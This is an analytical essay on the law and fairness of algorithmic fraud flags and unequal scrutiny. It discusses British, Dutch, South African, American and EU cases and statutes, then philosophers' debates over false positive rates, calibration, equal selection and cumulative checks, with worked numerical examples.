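Most disputes about flags concern indirect discrimination, because developers usually delete the protected trait and leave its proxies. British courts have generally treated a proxy as direct discrimination only when it matches the trait almost exactly, as pregnancy matches being female. A language course that 80% of migrants and 5% of citizens have taken would probably not qualify. Some legal scholars argue for a wider test, based on whether the person would have been treated the same but for the trait. Sargeant and colleagues accept in principle that this test can apply to algorithms. But they doubt that it covers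 a rule that sends people to manual review because the model's predictions about them are uncertain, since that uncertainty has many causes besides group membership.

### Britain: a different process as a disadvantage

Sargeant and colleagues make the fullest argument that unequal scrutiny can itself be unlawful. In their lending example, the model withholds its prediction when it is unsure, so applicants from groups with thin credit records more often have to wait for a loan officer to decide without a prediction. They argue that this difference is a detriment under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law. Because the detriment lies in the process, the argument would also cover an applicant who gets the loan.

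A claim of indirect discrimination would then have three stages. The applicant identifies the rule, here the uncertainty threshold, and shows that it puts their group at a particular disadvantage. The lender can still win by showing that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. To do so, it has to meet several requirements:

- It must name the aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals.
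- The rule must serve that aim. If loan officers judge uncertain cases no better than the model does, sending those cases to them achieves nothing.
- The rule must be reasonably necessary, which means considering less discriminatory alternatives. The lender could recalibrate the model, or show the officer the prediction with a warning.

The applicant's case is stronger if the unequal uncertainty comes from a fault that the lender could have corrected.

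(Sargeant and colleagues also list separate thresholds for each group as an alternative. That suggestion needs more defence than they give it, because a threshold that depends on race treats people differently because of race, which looks like direct discrimination.)

No British court has yet tested this argument, and both of its case studies, on credit and reoffending, are hypothetical. A judge might doubt that having a human decide is a disadvantage, because so much law treats human review as a protection. That objection is weaker for a fraud flag, since nobody would call a demand for three months of bank statements a protection. But a fraud flag is easier to justify, because a high risk score is some evidence that a claim is wrong, whereas a model's uncertainty is no evidence against the applicant.

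The model for Universal Credit advances, for example, flags foreigners 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but the typical delay is one day, which a court could find too slight to matter. If the same gap appeared in reviews that last for weeks, the disadvantage would be much easier to prove. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could then point out that flags on both groups are correct about equally often, which helps to justify the rule but doesn't remove the disadvantage to honest foreigners. DWP would still have to consider alternatives such as lighter checks, which reduce the burden without letting more fraud through.

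Public bodies also have a *public sector equality duty*, which applies even without proof that anyone was disadvantaged. It requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Nobody had to prove that it was. The duty begins when an authority buys a system and continues while it is in use. It is probably the most practical way to challenge a flagging system in Britain, since outsiders rarely have the data to prove a disadvantage. DWP's fairness assessment, for example, has no results for sex, ethnicity or disability. The department can answer that it asked claimants and too few replied, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough to meet the duty.

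Private companies have no such duty. Data protection law offers some safeguards, including the right to contest a decision, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limits these to decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. An organisation could therefore claim that the safeguards don't apply because its staff make every decision, even though software alone chose whom to check. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this rewards firms for adding a reviewer, who may bring in biases of their own. The Equality Act applies whether or not a person is involved in the decision.

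### The Netherlands: a ruling about privacy

In the SyRI case, a Dutch court considered whether selecting someone for investigation affects them enough to matter in law. SyRI linked records from many public bodies to find fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that an information bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a secret risk model. The bureau then restored the identities in suspicious cases and passed them to the ministry for social affairs, which could report people as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell the people who were reported.

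Six organisations, including a trade union federation, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But up to 17 categories of data could go into the system, and the state disclosed so little about the model that the court could not check whether the intrusion was necessary or proportionate.

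The judges found that a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person concerned, and they took that effect into account when weighing the intrusion into private life. A flag can therefore matter legally before anyone acts on it. The judges did not decide whether a report was an automated decision of the kind that European data protection law restricts.

Discrimination played a smaller part in the ruling. The court warned that SyRI might make links based on low income or an immigrant background, and noted that the state had used it only in poor districts. It identified this risk without comparing how often the system flagged different groups, which it could hardly have done without knowing how the model worked.

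The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, which seems to have found little fraud. The ruling has limited reach because it came from a lower court and concerned one piece of legislation, and because secrecy was among the main reasons for the result. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a more transparent system might survive a similar challenge. An agency could publish its variables, collect less data and still check one group far more than another.

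### South Africa: checks that keep people out

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to some 8 million adults with little or no income. Under the rules set out in the judgment *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), people had to apply online, and software checked their bank accounts and their records with bodies such as the tax service and the unemployment insurance fund. Anyone with more than R624 a month was ineligible. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that the bank check could treat any deposit as income, so someone could lose the grant because of a temporary loan. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

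Failing one of these checks usually meant refusal, not just delayed payment. The case also concerned unequal scrutiny between programmes. The government did not put people applying for South Africa's other means-tested grants through the automated bank check, and they could get help from staff at an office.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared the online-only rule and the automated bank and database checks unconstitutional. According to Gaffley, the online-only process affected the rights to equality and to social security. The court also required the government to let people present new evidence on appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary. The government had already conceded that the appeals were too narrow.

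The evidence about wrongful refusals is serious but uneven. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 research report suggesting that outdated employment records could exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic judgment* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the later appeal hearing the campaigners cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' appeals. The rejection rate is little evidence of how accurate the decisions were, because an appeal that only repeats the original check will nearly always give the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

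Gaffley also blames the digital process for the fall in approvals from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. But the rules introduced that April also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so the automated checks can't explain the whole fall.

The National Treasury argued that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method could prove people's income as reliably. In March 2025 the High Court gave the government leave to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. One judge questioned the online-only rule because some applicants are too poor to own a phone (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by 25 November, and the government was holding back its plan for a permanent income grant until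 it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Huskey v. State Farm

An American lawsuit more directly concerns scrutiny alone. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, accuse the insurer State Farm of using fraud-detection software that subjects Black customers' claims to more checks. *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) recounts their allegations. They say a storm tore the roof membrane off both Wynn's home and her white neighbour's, and both owners filed claims with State Farm on the same day. Wynn's claim allegedly took about three months longer and involved dozens more contacts with staff, as well as extra demands for documents, estimates and inspections.

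The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest.

| | White customers | Black customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Extra documents requested | 46% | 64% |
| At least three contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

Of the three differences, the one in paperwork is the most striking and the least likely to be due to chance. But raw percentages can't show that the customers had suffered similar damage, or that software caused the differences.

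The plaintiffs' claims under the Fair Housing Act fared differently depending on the wording of each provision. One paragraph forbids making a home "unavailable" because of race. Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed the claim under it in September 2023 because an insurer whose delay leaves a house with water damage hasn't made it unavailable in the legal sense. Residents generally have to show that the home became unfit to live in and that they left. The next paragraph forbids discrimination in the terms of a sale or in services connected with it. Kendall let the claim under that paragraph proceed because homeowners' insurance is closely enough related to buying a home, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* explains. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, as quoted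 in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

This ruling is significant for people who complain about checks because it lets a claim about slow and burdensome handling go forward. But it is preliminary, so the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' facts were true, including what they said about the software. Both women also say that State Farm paid them too little, so even a win might not settle whether a customer who waited months and then got the full amount has a valid claim. Their argument that longer waits and more effort make the insurance itself less valuable is the part of their case that would help such a customer.

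In the latest ruling listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, from January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to make the insurer hand over more evidence. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026. In a separate case, a property company accuses State Farm of presuming that claims from mostly Black postcodes are fraudulent. A judge refused in August 2024 to rule for the insurer without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024).

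### The American retreat from disparate impact

A welfare claimant with the same complaint would find it harder to win. Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences* that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. Private lawsuits under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes, also require proof of intent. An agency whose model was never given anyone's race can usually deny intent, even if the model selects Black claimants for far more checks.

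Gilman suggests that courts could read "intent" more broadly, though she acknowledges that this is not the law. She argues that there is now so much evidence of algorithmic bias that ignoring the possibility amounts to accepting it. The argument is reasonable when an agency knows about a disparity and does nothing, but weaker when the agency has looked for a disparity and tried to reduce it. She also notes that no American court has yet decided a discrimination challenge to a welfare algorithm, so her account of how such a challenge would fare is partly a prediction.

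Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called the doctrine unconstitutional and told agencies to bring their policies into line. A year later, the government removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law against discrimination in lending. Under the previous administration, the federal consumer finance regulator had signalled that lenders should search for less discriminatory models. Trump also revoked a 2023 order that required the agencies overseeing public benefits to plan how to prevent discrimination by AI.

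Cases like Huskey's can continue despite these changes, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 and an executive order can't overrule the Court. But the changes make federal agencies less likely to investigate such disparities, which leaves that work to people who may not know that software flagged them.

Claimants can also invoke due process. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, the government has had to offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. Gilman objects that individual hearings are a poor way to expose a fault that affects thousands of people. They are an even poorer remedy for someone whose benefits never ended. Suspending benefits falls between the two. Early in the pandemic, California suspended payments on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a commercial fraud-detection system had flagged as suspicious. More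 than 600,000 of them later turned out to be legitimate, according to a privacy group's complaint, which Gilman cites. Those claimants eventually cleared their names but went without the money in the meantime.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates *high-risk* systems before anyone has complained. For example, developers must examine their training data for possible bias, and public authorities must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act lists the high-risk uses in an annex, which treats the main kinds of scrutiny very differently.

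| Use | Treatment in the list of high-risk uses |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, or reducing or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Helping to examine visa applications | High-risk |
| Assessing creditworthiness | High-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud |
| Confirming by biometrics that people are who they say they are | Excluded |
| Selecting tax returns for audit | Not listed |
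| Moderating online content | Not listed |

A welfare agency might argue that a model that only picks claims for review doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but never those that profile people. Scoring a claimant's risk of fraud is almost certainly profiling, so the exemption is unlikely to help the agency if the system falls within the list.

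The Act's preamble adds that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as law enforcement, another high-risk category. These duties therefore don't apply to a model that selects ordinary tax returns for audit, however unequal its audits are. They probably do apply to a model that looks for errors in childcare benefits, even if the tax authority runs it, as it did in the Dutch affair.

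Classifying an AI system as high-risk doesn't forbid unequal checks, but it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. A flagged claimant who asked for an explanation would face much the same question that the SyRI court left open, which is whether a flag counts as such a decision.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. EU lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026, so an agency or claimant should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

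## Whether standard fairness criteria can capture unequal scrutiny

Public bodies that must show they looked for bias usually compare some rate between groups, as Amsterdam and Britain's benefits department did. The choice of rate matters, but a more basic doubt is whether any such rate can show that an agency distributes its scrutiny fairly.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

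1. Standard fairness criteria compare groups by counting yes-or-no decisions, such as flags, and outcomes, such as claims that turned out to be wrong.
2. The fairness of scrutiny also depends on how heavy a check is, how often the same people face one, what the system looks for, and on what grounds it selects people.
3. Two systems can produce identical counts and still differ in all these respects.
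4. So no criterion computed from those counts is enough to show that scrutiny is fair.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed, three of which use risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. An auditor can apply all eleven knowing only the predictions or scores, the outcomes and each person's group, without looking inside the algorithm. This is convenient when a company keeps its model secret, but it also means that the criteria can't show why the system flagged someone.

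Other criteria concern the grounds for a decision. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) discuss the rule that a model must not use race, and causal criteria that also try to remove race's indirect effects. They report that under one prominent causal definition, the only permissible algorithm is often one that makes the same decision about everybody. In such cases, an agency following the definition would have to check everyone or no one. The sceptic's argument therefore applies to statistical criteria, which most audits use.

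Tax audits and home visits give good reason to accept most of the second premise. Someone who thinks only consequences matter could deny that the grounds for a check matter in themselves, but would still have to care about how burdensome the check is and how often it recurs.

Two agencies can have identical error rates for each group and still differ in why they select people, how intrusive their checks are, and how often they check the same person. For example, one agency might ask people with unexplained income to upload a payslip, and seldom pick the same person twice. The other might send investigators to the homes of people who once took a language course, and visit the same homes every year.

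The argument therefore succeeds, but it doesn't show that unequal rates are harmless or that counting more things couldn't improve the criteria.

### Adding weight, time and target

A defender of statistical criteria can reply that the sceptic has shown only that auditors measure too little. On this view, auditors should treat the flag itself as the decision, because it burdens the person flagged whether or not their claim succeeds. They can then multiply the number of wrongful flags by the burden of each check, calculate a separate rate for each kind of error, and change one trait at a time to see which traits raise a score.

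Counting wrongful checks over several years can also show whether they fall on the same people. In the example, the agency wrongly flags 5.5% of honest people in A and 15.2% in B each year. If it picked different honest people at random every year, about 25% of honest people in A and 56% in B would face at least one wrongful check within five years. If it flagged the same people every year, those shares would stay at the annual rates, but each person flagged would go through five checks. The annual rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires records that follow individuals.

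This reply shows that statistics can describe unequal scrutiny. But each addition requires somebody to make a judgment that can't be derived from the formula, such as whether five checks on one person are worse than one check on each of five people, or whether an overclaimed credit and hidden income are the same kind of error.

Standard fairness criteria also require someone to choose which groups to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Hu (2025) that a score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, won't be calibrated for every possible group unless it predicts perfectly. Amsterdam had a similar problem with parents when it corrected its model for nationality.

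Agencies are often badly prepared for these choices. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that officials rarely settle their values before choosing a policy. They discover what they value by comparing particular policies and choosing between them. But a model's goals must be set in advance, so the choice of goals may fall to its developers, who have no authority to make it and may prefer whatever is technically convenient.

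Surveys can help officials decide how to weigh competing goals. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should divide free rides to court between Black and white residents. Black residents lived farther away, so their rides cost more. Giving them about 30% of the rides would keep 730 people out of jail for missing court, compared with 710 under an equal split. Only 19% of respondents chose the first option, and the average answer was to give Black residents 55% of the rides. An agency could similarly ask claimants how long a delay they would accept to avoid a home visit. The answers would probably vary as widely as they did in this survey, so officials would still have to choose the weights, but they could no longer present that choice as a technical matter.

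### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan goes further than the sceptic. He argues that if fairness is a property of an algorithm's statistics, it has only a tenuous connection to what happens to people, and if it is a property of the whole decision-making system, nobody can assess it by examining the algorithm alone. On this view, asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error.

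Narayanan imagines that reporters had found no racial gap in the errors of COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit. Likewise, honest migrants and honest citizens could both object to going six months without a refund, even if the two groups' error rates were equal. Narayanan thinks a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, explains many of the harms that critics attribute to biased algorithms. He also thinks agencies resist these protections because providing them takes staff.

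This is a good objection to auditing a model and ignoring what follows a flag, but it is less persuasive against statistics about the whole process. For example, Elzayn and colleagues measured whom the IRS actually audited, regardless of the mix of software, rules and budgets that led to the audits. Narayanan himself accepts that unequal error rates can alert people to discrimination, as long as nobody treats equal rates as a target.

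### Are unequal false positive rates unfair in themselves?

Even the improved measures usually start from the rate at which a system flags honest people, and philosophers disagree about whether a gap in that rate is unfair. Long argues that it isn't, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two classes by the same standard. In both classes, 80% of the Bs are correct, and the other 20% go to papers that deserved an A.

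| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in class 2 who deserved an A but got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that the student has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, where the teacher would have treated his paper the same way. If so, he has no grounds to complain that the marking was unfair to his class.

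The argument also applies to checks if the evidence about a person would be the same whichever group they belonged to. An honest migrant flagged for an unexplained bank transfer would also have been flagged if they were a citizen. But group membership can change the evidence. In the earlier example, the agency had long records on residents and almost none on recent arrivals, so a threshold of 10% led it to check every recent arrival but only about one honest resident in nine. An honest arrival has good reason to wish she were a long-term resident. Long can accept her complaint, because he agrees that people may object to a procedure that is less accurate than it needs to be. He would call it a complaint about poor evidence, though an outsider would notice the problem through the gap in false positive rates.

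Long also accepts different thresholds for groups that suffer differently from mistakes. Suppose again that a review costs an agency £50 and saves £500 when it finds a wrong claim. If the agency counts claimants' time at £15 an hour, a two-hour check adds £30 in group A and a six-hour check adds £90 in group B. The lowest chance of an error that justifies a check is then

(agency's cost + claimant's cost) / saving,

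which is 16% in A and 28% in B. On this reasoning the agency should check B less readily because its checks are heavier, regardless of how the false positive rates compare. (To avoid direct discrimination, it could set the threshold by each individual's burden, such as a long journey to an office, instead of by nationality.)

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion with an example about coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores which room the person is in, and its predictions are the best anyone could make from the information available. The coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

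| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predicted | 12 | 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet the false positive rates and hit rates both differ, because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict. The example violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria. Only calibration within groups survives, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. (Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts the surviving one too, arguing that people don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring.)

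Hedden's argument succeeds against the view that unequal rates are always unfair, because one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. It is less useful to an agency whose rates are unequal. Hedden is concerned mainly with predictions and only secondarily with how people use them. He also acknowledges that a room has no effect on a coin, whereas race can influence both how people behave and what an agency's records contain. The coin example looks fair because readers know exactly why the rates differ, but an agency seldom knows why rates differ among its claimants.

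*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) gives error rates more importance. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them, and the right treatment depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Airport staff search travellers on slight suspicion because a needless search is a small harm and a missed bomb is a disaster. A criminal court demands near certainty because convicting an innocent person is a serious harm. A court that demanded less proof to convict black defendants would be discriminating against them. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, as a sign of how the system weighs the two kinds of mistake.

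In the A and B example, the system wrongly flags 5.5% of honest people in A and misses 44% of the wrong claims, a ratio of about 0.13. In B it wrongly flags 15.2% and misses 25%, a ratio of 0.61, nearly five times as high. The agency appears to mind bothering honest people much less when they belong to B.

Hellman warns that a difference in base rates can produce the same gap even if the agency weighs the harms identically. She concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but are not unfair in themselves, and that they give whoever uses the system a duty to find out whether its data are biased or reflect past injustice.

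Despite their dispute, all three philosophers would let an auditor treat a large gap in error rates as a reason to investigate, because Long and Hedden, like Hellman, accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem. They disagree about what the agency owes anyone if the investigation finds accurate data and a consistent threshold. Hellman would still want the agency to consider whether the data reflect an earlier injustice that the checks would entrench.

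### The price of equal selection

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, including Goel, a co-inventor of the threshold test, argue that equalising rates across groups can harm the people it is meant to help. Their main example is diabetes screening. They assume that a test is worth its cost and inconvenience for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. In their data, that includes 76% of white Americans and 93% of Asian Americans. To equalise the rates, doctors could test the riskiest 85% of each group. The threshold would then fall to about 1% for white patients, some of whom would have a test that wasn't worthwhile, and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients, some of whom would miss a useful one. Equalising the share of diabetes cases that doctors miss has similar effects.

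A fraud check is different because it mostly burdens the person checked and benefits somebody else. To see who would be worse off under equal selection, suppose the agency still makes 1,000 checks but selects 10% of each group. It adds 200 checks in A, which find something wrong 15% of the time, and drops 200 in B, which would have found something wrong 20% of the time. Both rates are below the original hit rate of 30% because the agency had already chosen the most suspicious claims.

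| | Before: A | Before: B | After: A | After: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 600 | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| Hits | 180 | 120 | 210 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% | 26% | 40% |
| Wrongful checks | 420 | 280 | 590 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 15.2% | 7.7% | 6.5% |

The agency finds 290 wrong claims instead of 300 and makes 710 wrongful checks instead of 700. Honest people in B are much better off. Taxpayers are worse off, and so are honest people in A, 170 more of whom face a check. Honest people in A could now complain that the agency flags them on weaker evidence, and the hit rates would support their complaint.

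Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how burdensome the checks are. If a wrongful check takes two hours in A and six in B, equal selection adds 340 hours of wasted time in A and removes 960 in B, so the total falls by about a quarter, from 2,520 hours to 1,900. An auditor who counted only the number of people wrongly checked would conclude that equal selection had made the system slightly worse.

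So the argument about diabetes doesn't automatically apply to scrutiny. It does apply where a check protects the person checked, as when a bank stops a thief's payment from a customer's account, or where checks often reveal that a claimant is owed more. Reducing such checks in B would deprive members of B of a benefit too.

Equal selection is easiest to accept when the check is only a small burden on each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, which scan every passenger's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others. The false positive rate is 100%, because every honest passenger is checked without cause. Most people still regard this as fair, but few would if the check were a home visit.

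### People flagged by several systems

A benefits office, a tax authority, a bank and a landlord's screening company can each pass a fairness audit even if the same honest person has to deal with all of them in one year. Narayanan observes that fairness definitions tend to cover one decision-making system at a time, so they miss harms that depend on who has to face such systems in the first place. In his example, employers use automated job interviews mainly for jobs such as shop and call-centre work, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes even if every interview program treats men and women, or black and white applicants, the same.

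Suppose every system wrongly flags 5% of honest people a year, whatever their group. The share of a group's honest members who are flagged still depends on how many systems they deal with and whether those systems flag the same people.

| Systems each person deals with | At least one wrongful check in a year | Three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 0% |
| Five, flagging independently | 23% | 0.1% |
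| Five, all flagging the same people | 5% | 5% |

A group that relies on several public programmes could be in the second row while a wealthier group is in the first. The third row could arise if the agencies bought the same software or shared the same faulty record. The average number of wrongful checks per person is 0.25 in both the second and third rows, so it would hide the concentration of checks on the same people in the third. Someone who has to prove her identity to five organisations in a year is much worse off than five people who each do it once, even though each organisation sees only an ordinary false alarm.

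An auditor could count these checks by linking the organisations' records, but the resulting database of everyone they had suspected would be at least as sensitive as the linked records in the SyRI case. Asking a sample of people how many checks they had faced would be less intrusive, though they might not know which checks a system had triggered.

A single agency can fix this more simply by recording that it cleared someone and why, so that the same bank transfer doesn't lead to another check next year. A model that doesn't use earlier clearances will keep flagging people whose circumstances look unusual but are legitimate.

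### Fewer checks and wider ratios

Most agencies can check only a small share of cases. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue that this limit widens the relative gap between groups, and that a more accurate model widens it further.

In their model, true risk follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but different averages. An algorithm sees a noisy version of the risk and selects everyone above a threshold. Far out in the tail of the curves, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to

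exp(*t* × ρ × Δ).

Here *t* is the threshold, ρ measures how closely the scores follow true risk (from 0 to 1), and Δ is the gap between the groups' average risks. Because the three are multiplied, a modest gap in risk can have a large effect when the agency uses an accurate score to select few people.

Suppose two equally large groups have average risks half a standard deviation apart. The table shows how many times more likely a member of the riskier group is to be checked.

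| Share of all people checked | Weak scores (ρ = 0.4) | Scores that match true risk (ρ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 3.9 |

If an agency's budget shrank, the ratio between groups could nearly double even if its code stayed the same. When scores predict poorly, the ratio stays low because chance plays a larger part in who crosses the threshold.

Moon and colleagues tested the idea on risk scores for 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system and about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. The top 5% of scores included 9.1% of families in inner Toronto and 3.2% of those in outer Toronto, and 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. The ratios between groups grew as the researchers selected fewer people. Their evidence about accuracy is weaker. They imitated less accurate models by adding random noise to the scores, which is bound to blur differences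 between groups, so little can be inferred from the result about what happens when an agency replaces one real model with a better one.

Both applications also concern help, and the argument changes when selection is a burden. Moon and colleagues defend ratios because, when help is scarce, a small absolute difference can put it practically out of reach for a group. But when checks are scarce, most people are left alone. With perfect scores in the table above, cutting the share of people checked from 20% to 1% reduces the riskier group's chance of a check from 27% to 1.6%, and the other group's from 13% to 0.4%. The ratio between the two groups' chances doubles, while the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about one. Members of the riskier group are better off, but they make up a larger share of the people checked, which could strengthen the impression that they are natural suspects.

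A wider ratio between the groups' check rates also doesn't violate the standard of equal evidence. If the scores are more accurate, the agency has better grounds for each check and may need to check fewer honest people to find the same number of wrong claims. Someone who objects to the ratio has to argue that the groups' different risks result from injustice, or that the target exaggerates them.

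Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies report the ratio at several levels of capacity and accuracy, and consider placing everyone above some score in one band and choosing among them by lottery. For checks, a lottery would spread the burden beyond the people with the highest scores and make it harder for dishonest people to learn how to stay below the threshold. It would also lower the hit rate. If the top 1,000 cases include 300 wrong claims and the next 1,000 include 200, drawing 1,000 at random from all 2,000 would find about 250, and about 50 more honest people would have to explain themselves than if the agency checked the top 1,000.
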